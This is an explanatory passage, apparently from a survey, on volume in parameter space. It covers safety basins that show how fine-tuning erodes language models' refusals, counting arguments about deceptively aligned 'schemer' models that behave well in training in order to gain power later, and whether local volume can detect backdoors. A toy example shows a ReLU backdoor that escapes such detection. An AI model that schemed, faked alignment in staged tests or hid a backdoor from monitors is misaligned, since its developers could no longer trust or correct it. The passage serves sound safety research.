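The other 37 settings compute mirror images or negatives of these functions. Functions that need only one working unit, or none, have more settings because the remaining weights can vary to some extent without changing the function.

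Guess-and-check removes the functions that do not fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The probability of ending with a fitting function f is P(f) divided by the total prior probability of all fitting functions. If the only training example is x = 1 with correct answer 1, 14 settings fit, and 10 of them compute the second function in the table.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that SGD chooses functions with roughly these probabilities. Peleg and Hein object that the paper's approximation requires infinitely wide networks. At finite width the match can be poor, as the 13.5-point difference between guess-and-check and properly initialized SGD shows. According to Pakman and colleagues, a second paper by Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that a function's probability under random weights can fall roughly exponentially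 with measures of its complexity. Changing the random weights to weaken this bias toward simple functions made generalization worse.

The prior also explains why more data should help random solutions. Suppose the correct function has prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Guess-and-check then needs at most 2¹⁰⁰ draws on average. A function wrong on 5 percent of inputs passes a test of N random examples with probability 0.95ᴺ. With about 1,450 examples, guess-and-check therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of ending with a function that is wrong on 5 percent or more of inputs. With 100 examples, the same argument gives no guarantee. In general, the required number of examples grows with the logarithm of 1/P(f), not directly with the number of weights.

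This suggests that the data-size explanation would be better if it considered the number of examples relative to the complexity of the task. Forty points might be plenty for a two-dimensional spiral, while 600 images might be too few for ten classes of clothing. None of these experiments measured data size this way, so this remains a conjecture.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights of limited size. They consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit N training examples to a given precision. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely approximates the correct function, then the chance of a noticeable error on a new input is, with high probability, at most of order

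w·d·W·D / N,

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The small network can be part of the large one, and only the weights into its units have to take particular values. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, that is about 100,000 of the 10 million weights. When weights are continuous, the probability that any of them is exactly zero is zero, so Madhow and Wang had to prove that the small network still works when its weights are slightly off. The factor d comes from this step.

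The theorem makes no assumption about the optimizer, but its guarantees are weak at practical sizes. In this example, it gives no guarantee until N is well above 100,000. A second theorem allows for wrong training labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error can be as large as W·ε, so at width 100 the bound is already useless if 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

### Volume or simplicity

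The toy network shows why Pakman and colleagues see the volume hypothesis as only a consequence of simplicity bias (see the first section). Of the 14 fitting settings, 10 output 0 for x = −1, so most of the volume generalizes if 0 is the correct answer there. Only two settings generalize if the correct answer is −1, even though the volumes are the same. The claim that networks generalize because good solutions have more volume therefore does not explain why the solutions with more volume are the good ones. Simplicity bias offers an explanation, provided that real tasks tend to have simple solutions.

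But that answer requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on volume. If "simple" just means "probable under random weights", the two explanations are the same. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues compared probability with separate measures of complexity, which makes their results useful here.

The volume hypothesis can also be tested on any particular task, without defining simplicity, by comparing typical networks that fit the training data with trained ones. Peleg and Hein's random and trained networks had the same architecture and fitted the same 16 images, so the difference in their accuracy must come from how SGD moves through parameter space. Neither volume nor the simplicity of random functions is therefore enough to explain what training finds.

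## Safety basins in the weights of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can weaken these refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Fine-tuning moves the weights, so several research groups have asked how far the weights can move before the refusals fail. They use the term "safety basin" for the region of weights where the model still refuses harmful requests. It is a low-loss region if the loss is defined as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Researchers usually measure the basin along straight lines in random directions, so the earlier questions about thin directions and hidden volume apply here too.

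### Random changes and the VISAGE score

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea of safety basins in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They draw a random direction, scale each layer's part of it to the same length as that layer's weights, and add α times the result to the model's weights. At α = 0.5, the change is half as large as the weights. At each of 20 steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, they give the changed model 80 harmful requests and count every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure.

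In all four open-weight chat models they examined, the failure rate stayed near its original value up to some distance and then rose almost like a step. The VISAGE score summarizes such a plot in one number, the average safety margin:

VISAGE = average of (100 − failure rate in percent), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

The printed formula includes only points where the failure rate is below 100 percent. Peng and colleagues average the score over three random directions because adding more hardly changed it. The table gives their scores under different system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation.

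| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | has none | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the system prompt lowers the older Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8, even though the weights stay the same. A safety basin therefore depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

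The VISAGE score is a poor measure of width because it leaves out the points where the model always fails. Suppose model A never fails up to |α| = 0.1 and always fails beyond that. Only its safe points count, so it scores 100. Model B never fails up to 0.4 and fails 90 percent of the time beyond that, so it scores 82, although its basin is four times as wide. If the always-failing points counted as zero, A would score 20 and B would still score 82. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work.

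They also propose using the score to predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning, but they tested this on only two models. After fine-tuning on the same small set of harmful examples, LLaMA2 failed on 85.2 percent of 520 requests, and Vicuna, which has the lower score, failed on 89.2 percent. With the largest set, the figures were 95.4 and 96.7 percent. Such small differences between two models are little evidence that the score can predict this.

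Peng and colleagues conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin. This is true by definition if the basin is the set of safe weights, and it becomes a useful prediction only if one can map the basin before fine-tuning.

Even modest random changes to the weights may make a model somewhat less safe. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that weight noise and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) consistently raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model with the highest score in the table. Different noise levels or test requests could explain why this result disagrees with the plots, but the basin floor may also be less flat than the plots suggest.

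### Most directions, the worst direction and fine-tuning

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find by following gradients, and with the direction from a model's original weights to its fine-tuned weights. They scaled all changes to the same length, so that only the direction differed. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B's refusals.

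| Direction | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Random | Intact up to a certain distance, then a collapse |
| Worst direction found | Lost at the smallest step plotted, along with every other ability |
| Towards the developer's own long-context version | Similar to a random direction |
| Towards a version fine-tuned on general instructions | Lost sooner and more steeply |
| Towards a version fine-tuned on harmful data | Lost quickly, while math, coding and general knowledge held up |

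Refusals failed after a much shorter distance along the gradient from code with hidden security flaws than along the gradient from safe code for the same tasks. General knowledge lasted for about the same distance in both directions. Because the distance at which refusals fail depends on the direction, a single radius cannot describe this region.

Peng and colleagues found that general ability declines gradually as the weights move further from their original values, and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues also found basins for math, coding and general knowledge, and attribute the difference to scoring. Basins appeared when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but the landscape was smooth when they used the probabilities the model assigned to answers. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever the probability of a refusal is above 50 percent. Noise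 that lowers this probability from 99 to 51 percent leaves the score unchanged, but slightly more noise flips the answer.

Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect is not the whole explanation. They added noise to Qwen2.5-7B and gave it a harmful request, always picking the most probable next word. The noise was large enough to change the wording of the answer, but the model still refused every time. This example covers only one request and ten versions of the model.

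Basins also grow with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, and the one with 32 billion had a basin nearly twice as wide as the one with 7 billion.

### What random directions can rule out

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues state with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of directions leave safety fully intact at a noise scale of 0.01, the standard deviation of the change to each weight. A few dozen tests are enough to support such a statement. If at least 10 percent of all directions failed, the probability that 44 random directions would all pass would be at most

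0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097,

which is below 1 percent. Anyone who tests 44 random directions and sees no failures can therefore make the same claim. The version of the test that Chen and colleagues used also computes an upper limit, so it would need 51.

If all 100,000 sampled directions had passed, the test would have supported a figure of 99.995 percent, so a result close to 90 percent would mean that nearly one direction in ten failed.

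The noise scale is less certain than the percentage. Elsewhere in the paper, the safety score of the same model stays exactly constant only up to a scale of 0.001, and its coding score is zero from 0.006 onwards. The paper also gives two different scales for another calculation, 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in the appendix.

The number of weights does not enter the calculation with 44 directions, which is why so few tests are enough. But the result only concerns the share of directions that are safe, and fine-tuning does not choose its direction at random. In n dimensions, the average overlap between a random direction and any given one, measured by the size of the cosine between them, is

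√(2/(πn)),

or about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. The chance that a random direction has an overlap above 0.01 with a given direction is about one in 10 to the power 152,000. Random tests therefore cannot detect a single thin direction, whether one runs 44 of them or 100,000.

Suppose a model refuses unless its weights move by more than 1 along one particular direction. Noise with a scale of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 251, but it moves the model only about 0.003 along that direction. Random noise would need a length of roughly 84,000 to cause failures. Even with a million such directions, it would typically need a length of about 17,000. Training can cause failures by moving the weights only a little more than 1, because it follows the gradient, which can point almost straight along one of these directions.

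Peng and colleagues acknowledge that random directions miss the path of fine-tuning, a problem that also affects the bowl-shaped loss plots described earlier. To show how harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of the basin, they had to fine-tune the model first, then plot along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights.

### How uneven the basin is

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the basin in two directions that are more relevant than random ones. The alignment direction runs from a base model without safety training to the aligned model. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on harmful data. The table gives the largest change, in relative units, at which each model still met the paper's safety threshold.

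| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Peng and colleagues found that models stay safe over a considerable distance in random directions. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that perpendicular changes quickly destroy safety cannot be true in general. The harmful directions must be a small minority of the perpendicular ones.

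The overlaps that Yang and colleagues report do not support the conclusion either. The harmful direction had an average overlap of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, while random directions had 0.0085. They take this as evidence that the harmful direction is unusually close to perpendicular. But a random direction in 7 billion dimensions should have an overlap of about 0.00001. An overlap of 0.0085 is typical of a space with about 8,800 dimensions, so their figure for random directions is not a valid baseline for the full parameter space.

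Their training method penalizes movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. With some harmful examples mixed into the data, it produced harmful answers 6.9 percent of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 35.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Since nearly all movement is perpendicular to any one direction, some of this benefit may come from keeping the model close to its starting weights.

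### A connected region measured along straight lines

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) use VISAGE as a measure of the basin's size. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 21.1, and their method for restoring safety gave 56.1. They interpret the higher score as a wider and deeper basin that makes the model more robust to noise and further adaptation, but the score is based only on tests with random noise.

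*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety basin as the region of all weights that are connected to the aligned model and have a failure rate below a threshold. The paper says that VISAGE quantifies the volume of this region, and calculates VISAGE along 100 random straight lines.

The measurement does not match the definition because, as in volume estimates, straight lines miss parts of the basin that only a curved path can reach. A fine-tuned model can belong to the basin even if the straight line to it passes through unsafe weights. VISAGE can also count points outside the basin, because it averages over the whole line instead of stopping at the first failure. It therefore includes safe weights beyond an unsafe gap, even if no safe path connects them to the start.

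VISAGE would not measure volume even if the basin had no bends, because it averages over distance, while volume scales with distance to the power n. Suppose a model never fails inside its basin and always fails outside it, and failures score zero. If the basin widens from 0.20 to 0.22 in every direction, the VISAGE score rises from 40 to 44. In 7 billion dimensions, the volume grows by about 290 million orders of magnitude.

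The score also depends partly on how safe a model is before anyone adds noise. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmless examples with large gradients, its score fell from 78.5 to 48.8, and its failure rate without noise rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent. With medium-gradient examples, the score was 65.5 and the failure rate 5.8 percent. These results show that the choice of harmless data affects how well refusals survive, but a lower score can come from a shallower basin, a narrower one, or both.

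### A guarantee for every direction

Chen and colleagues have a reply to the objection that random tests miss thin directions. Instead of always using the same weights θ, one can add fresh random noise ε with standard deviation σ to every weight and let the model answer with θ + ε. Let p(θ) be the average score of this smoothed model on a benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1. A known theorem then gives a lower limit for any other weights θ′:

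p(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The limit depends on how far θ′ is from θ but not on the direction, so it covers the worst direction too. It holds because the clouds of noisy weights around θ and θ′ overlap. If the two points are close together, most networks drawn from one cloud could just as well have come from the other, so the average scores cannot differ much.

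The main example in the paper uses p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. With these values, the guaranteed score falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and to 0.5 at 0.0038. Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the radius of the guaranteed region, but the guaranteed score at that distance is only 0.02. To guarantee 0.5 at 0.01, the smoothed model's score would have to start at about 0.9996.

Even a radius of 0.01 is much too small for real fine-tuning. The table gives the distances that Chen and colleagues measured from Qwen2.5-7B.

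| Other model | Distance | Multiple of the guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful data | 0.071 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 | 25 |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 314 |
| Base model | 26 | 2,600 |
| Long-context version | 152 | 15,200 |
| Math version | 1,821 | 182,000 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of these changes falls within the guaranteed region, but they say ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin, whose radius they put at 251. That figure is the length of random noise with a scale of 0.003, so it gives little evidence of how far the basin extends in other directions. The model fine-tuned on harmful data is only 0.071 away, but safety collapses at a much shorter distance in that kind of direction than in random ones.

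The guarantee is small for the same reason that random tests miss thin directions. Noise with a total length of 251 moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one direction. Because the guarantee must hold in every direction, it has to use the smaller figure, which is lower by a factor of √n, or about 84,000. More noise would enlarge the guarantee but also damage the model. For the shortest distance in the table, guaranteeing a score of 0.5 from a starting score of 0.9 would require a noise scale of about 0.055, nine times the level at which the coding score reached zero.

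The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so users would have to add noise to the fine-tuned model as well. A model can fail without noise even if most of its noisy versions refuse. For example, suppose refusals fail only within 0.0001 of θ along one direction. The model then fails at θ, but with a noise scale of 0.003, about 97 percent of its noisy versions refuse. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) that worked on the original LLaMA2 model worked much less often on some slightly changed versions. The theorem also covers only the benchmark used to measure p, so it does not rule out failures on other requests.

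Chen and colleagues suggest that, in practice, harmless fine-tuning reduces a model's abilities no more than random noise does, since such training is meant to improve the model. They tested this on GPT-2 models with 127 million weights and found that adding noise to the weights during pretraining reduced later forgetting. After the longest fine-tuning run on ordinary web text, the loss on the original type of text was 6.69 with this method and 8.53 without it.

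But their figures do not support an upper limit at equal distances. For the model trained without added noise, random noise with a scale of 0.015 raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.29. Fine-tuning on web text raised the loss to 6.26, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far, according to the units in their table.

Resistance to noise did not always carry over to fine-tuning either. A model trained with strong dropout, which adds noise to the signals inside the network, had a loss of 3.72 under the largest random change, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model. After the longest fine-tuning run on math, their losses were almost the same, at 7.47 and 7.64.

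## Volume arguments about deceptive AI

Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour helps it reach other goals later, once its developers rely on it. They call such a model a schemer, or deceptively aligned. On the training data, a capable schemer gives the same answers as a model that shares its developers' goals, so both have the same training loss. Which model emerges then depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendencies to favour some well-fitting networks over others. Several arguments about these biases depend on volumes in parameter space.

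Estimates of the risk of scheming differ widely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that developers train with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He estimates a probability of about 25 percent that it would scheme, meaning that it would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

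### Counting goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety (2026)* describes the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Carlsmith's strict version counts goals. A model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming. He does not specify what this version counts, and he admits that it is not especially principled.

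Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, counts models, but sorts them by their goals. He compares them to three people who all follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, because he fears punishment. Hubinger argues that there is only one way to be Christ and several ways to be Luther, but a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything.

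He then restates the argument in terms of simplicity, measured by the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm. Every capable model needs a model of the world and a procedure for pursuing objectives, so he treats these as equally long in all three classes and compares only the objectives. A Christ has to contain the full training objective, while a Pascal needs only the simplest possible long-term objective, whose length doesn't grow as the training objective becomes more complicated. Pascals need extra reasoning steps each time they run, so a bias towards fast computation would count against them. Hubinger thinks developers will move away from such a bias because it makes models generalize worse.

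Counting and simplicity are closely related, and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post calls them "two sides of the same coin". Suppose all programs are 100 bits long. If one goal takes 10 bits to specify, the other 90 are free, so 2⁹⁰ programs have that goal. If another goal takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ programs have it.

### Functions and weight settings

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false: networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs, so training should nearly always produce overfitting.

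Their example is four-digit addition, which has 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. About 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions fit a training set of 992 questions perfectly. If all of these were equally likely, the chance of getting at least half of the other questions right would be about one in 10 to the power 185 million, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

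Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. In a draft of their post, they objected more narrowly that the argument counts functions when it should count the weight settings that compute them.

The earlier toy network with 81 weight settings shows the difference. Three functions fit the training example x = 1 with correct answer 1, and a total of 14 weight settings compute them.

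| Function | Probability if functions are equally likely | Probability if weight settings are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| x for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones | 33% | 71% |
| x for every input | 33% | 14% |
| the absolute value of x | 33% | 14% |

In the discussion of the post, Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said his preferred counting arguments had always been about weight settings. He also argued that a proper count predicts generalization. Many curves pass through a set of points on a line, but many programs also produce the line itself, because a short program leaves room for extra code that has no effect.

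Hubinger's talk fits this reading only loosely. One critic asked how there could be a single Christ in parameter space, since symmetries give every network infinitely many copies. Hubinger answered that the talk presented the argument at a very high level. He said he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space, but did not think anyone understood that space well enough to do so effectively.

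One of the post's authors replied that a correct version would use the distribution of initial weights and would therefore not be a counting argument. Engineers choose that distribution, so its probabilities are known and do not rest on the principle of indifference. The two sides disagree less about method than the exchange suggests, because both accept that the classes should be compared in weight space. Neither has yet done so.

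### From volume to probability

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula for what such a comparison would have to establish. For two low-loss classes of networks, A and B,

log(P(A)/P(B)) = log(V(A)/V(B)) + log(D(A)/D(B)).

P is the probability that training ends in a class, and V is the probability that random initial weights fall in it. D is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density there. Before training, D is 1 for both classes, so P depends only on V.

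The formula is true by definition. One form of the volume hypothesis is that, for suitable classes, the volume term is still the larger of the two at the end of training. If schemers had 1,000 times the volume of honest models, but training favoured honest models by a factor of 4,000 per unit of volume, honest models would be four times as likely.

With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives a meaning to Hubinger's remark that alignment is some number of "bits underwater". A 10-bit disadvantage means that schemers are about 1,000 times as likely, and he thinks a modest intervention might overcome it. A 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a fundamentally different way of training. He does not know which is closer to the truth.

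Volume measurements would have to be extremely precise to test these arguments. With 7 billion weights, a region one part in a million wider in every direction than another has about 10,000 bits more volume.

Carlsmith doubts that simpler goals give schemers much of an advantage. A capable model already needs concepts such as honesty to understand its training, so its goal only has to point to one of them. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

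A saving of 50 bits is negligible if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing. In the volume version of the argument, however, each extra bit halves the volume, so saving 50 bits increases the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Small disadvantages for the schemer then matter just as much. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to defect. The local volume of Pythia 31M corresponds to nearly 39 bits per weight, so at that rate two extra weights would cancel the schemer's advantage. Nobody knows how large these disadvantages are, and such small differences could decide the argument either way.

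### Why nobody has measured the classes

Measuring the two volumes would first require a test for whether a given weight setting is a schemer. Behaviour on the training data cannot be that test, because both classes behave the same there. Hubinger expects that staged opportunities to misbehave would expose some early schemers, but that more capable models would recognize the opportunities as staged.

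The measurement would also have to cover all of parameter space, including regions far from any trained network. Pakman and colleagues managed this only for small image classifiers with binary weights. Scheming requires a model to understand its own training, which networks of that size are far from able to do.

Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a "goal slot", a separate part of the network that holds the goal and could be changed without affecting the rest. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behaviour. If they are right, we can infer little about volume from the number of goals we can imagine, because those goals do not correspond to different settings of the same few weights.

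Small experiments are limited evidence against scheming for a similar reason. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to move right instead of collecting the coin. Randomizing the coin's position in a few percent of the training episodes fixed this, although many other rules would also have fitted those episodes. Defenders of the counting argument reply that this agent could not scheme. They want to compare only models that can already plan and deceive, and the volumes could be quite different among those models.

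### A simple goal can have a small volume

Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes that a short description implies a large volume, but only the reverse is reliable. A large volume implies a short description because functions that random weights are more likely to compute take fewer bits to identify. For example, if random weights compute a function with probability one in 1,000, about 10 bits are enough to identify it, once the architecture and the initial distribution are known.

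A function with a short description can still have a tiny volume. "Copy the input" is a very short program, but a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a single layer without an activation function can carry it out only if each of its million weights is close to 0 or 1. If the initial weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that all of them are within 0.01 of the right value is about one in 10 to the power 2 million. Likewise, a schemer's goal could take only a few words to state but require a network with many precisely set weights.

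### Lower bounds cannot rank the classes

The volume around one network also differs from the total volume of its class. Suppose all honest models lie in one region, and the region for each possible schemer goal is a trillion times smaller. With a million possible goals, honest models have a million times more total volume than schemers, but with 2⁵⁰ goals, schemers have about 1,000 times more. Measuring the volume around one schemer and one honest model would give the same result in both cases.

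Estimating volume along random rays adds the errors described in earlier sections. The invented figures below are base-10 logarithms of volume, and each row is a lower bound on the next.

| What is measured | Honest models | Schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Ray estimate around one network | −1,000 | −1,200 |
| Its whole star-shaped neighbourhood | −990 | −1,100 |
| The whole low-loss region around it | −980 | −900 |
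| All regions in the class | −950 | −700 |

The ray estimates make the honest class look larger by 200 orders of magnitude, but the schemer class is actually larger by 250. Both estimates are still valid lower bounds. Ranking the classes requires a lower bound for one that exceeds an upper bound for the other, and ray sampling does not provide useful upper bounds. With different numbers, the estimates could make the schemer class look larger when the honest class is actually larger.

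Knowing the volumes exactly would still not be enough to tell which class training selects. Hubinger's argument from simplicity applies if training reaches much the same solution regardless of its early steps. In support, he cites research by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling. However, Peleg and Hein's comparison of trained and random networks shows that the density term can matter a lot.

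Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case where the outcome of training does depend on its early steps. Early in training, a model may pursue rough substitutes for the intended goal. Once it understands how training works, turning these substitutes into long-term goals could take only a small change and immediately improve its performance, because the model would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. This argument doesn't rely on volume, so evidence about volumes can't refute it.

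### Detecting hidden behaviour by volume

Measuring a single suspicious network is a more modest aim than ranking whole classes. Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume can eventually help detect "backdoors, scheming, or other unwanted hidden behavior". A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The idea is that hidden behaviour takes extra information to specify, which should make the network's local volume unusually small.

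The best evidence is the poisoned image classifier, whose local volume was smaller even on clean training images, where its behaviour looked normal. But poisoning also made the network worse on new images in general, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem, whereas such a test can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Whether local volume reveals such a backdoor depends on how the network implements it. Suppose one ReLU unit adds

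max(0, w·t + b)

to the output, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With w = 20 and b = −10, the unit adds 10 when the trigger is present and nothing otherwise. Setting w to 0 removes the backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the measurement data, w has no effect on any measured output, so the two networks have exactly the same neighbourhood and the same local volume.

Local volume could reveal a different backdoor. With w = 10 and b = 0, the unit also adds 10 when the trigger is present, but raising b by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every ordinary output, so the network tolerates only smaller changes to b. Local volume can reveal hidden behaviour only if that behaviour makes the network more sensitive to parameter changes on the tested inputs.

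Calling a volume "unusually small" also requires a baseline. Local volume generally falls during training, so a small value could mean that a model is deceptive or only that it has learned more. A developer with one new model may not have an equally capable, known-honest model to compare it with.

Hubinger's simplicity argument is also a problem for detecting schemers by searching for small volumes. If schemers are likely because their goals take fewer bits to specify, a typical schemer should have a larger local volume than an honest model, and the search would miss it. The simplicity argument and the assumption that schemers have small volumes could both be right if each schemer has a small volume but schemers are extremely numerous, or if the extra reasoning they need takes more bits than their simpler goals save.

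EleutherAI found that local volume was not competitive for this purpose. Methods that use a model's internal signals have had more success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* tested eight language models with backdoors, four of them made by other researchers. Its detector ranks groups of inputs by mismatches in activations, which are a network's internal values. In all eight models, the group with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the typical group, where the threshold for the top 5 percent was 1.645. The trigger was among the inputs in these tests, whereas Scherlis and Belrose hope to detect hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

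### The safety case for singular learning theory

Supporters of singular learning theory want to learn more from the loss landscape than a single volume. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) says that interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, should at minimum be able to distinguish a deceptive model from an aligned one. He starts from the hypothesis that the geometry around a trained network reflects the algorithm it has learned. For example, if a ReLU unit never activates, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the loss, so an unused part of the network shows up as a flat direction.

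One of his tools is the susceptibility, which measures how an average property of networks near the trained one responds to a small change in the training data. If a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, the property changes by approximately

χ·h,

where χ is the susceptibility. The property can be the loss when only one part of the network varies. By comparing many examples and many parts, Hoogland and his colleagues could separate the attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text from other heads in a language model. In the long run, he hopes to use such measurements to choose training data that produce the intended values.

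This could address a weakness of the counting arguments by replacing guesses about classes of goals with measurements of actual mechanisms. However, the formula for χ describes small changes to the training data, and the method would also have to work in situations that the data do not contain, since a schemer may behave differently only there. Hoogland suggests that adding higher-order terms may be enough for larger changes, but this has not been shown.

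Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that two mechanisms can agree on all data like the training data and disagree elsewhere, so tests on held-out data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. Levine adds that the Bayesian theory favours the mechanism with the smallest learning coefficient, which need not be the one the developers intended. If a deceptive mechanism fitted the data as well as the intended one and had a smaller coefficient, the theory would favour the deceptive one.

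Even very small cases are unsolved. Levine proposes a one-dimensional version of the coin game and asks how likely a network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". The answer is known for linear policies, but not for a network with two hidden units.

It is also unclear whether the theory's predictions apply to the largest models. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan (2024) raised the concern that the theory predicts sudden transitions between kinds of solution, while the loss of large language models usually falls smoothly. Murfet replied that transformers with about three million weights went through four or five distinct stages of training, most of which were hard to see in the loss. He said it was still unclear whether this was relevant to very large models, and that applying results about Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification.

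Researchers have since applied related methods to larger models. Levine cites a 2026 study by Murfet and colleagues that found tens of thousands of candidate structures in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights. Langevin sampling is slow, which is another obstacle. Finding candidate structures is also easier than showing that one of them would make a model deceive its developers, and Levine describes the validation of this research to date as preliminary.
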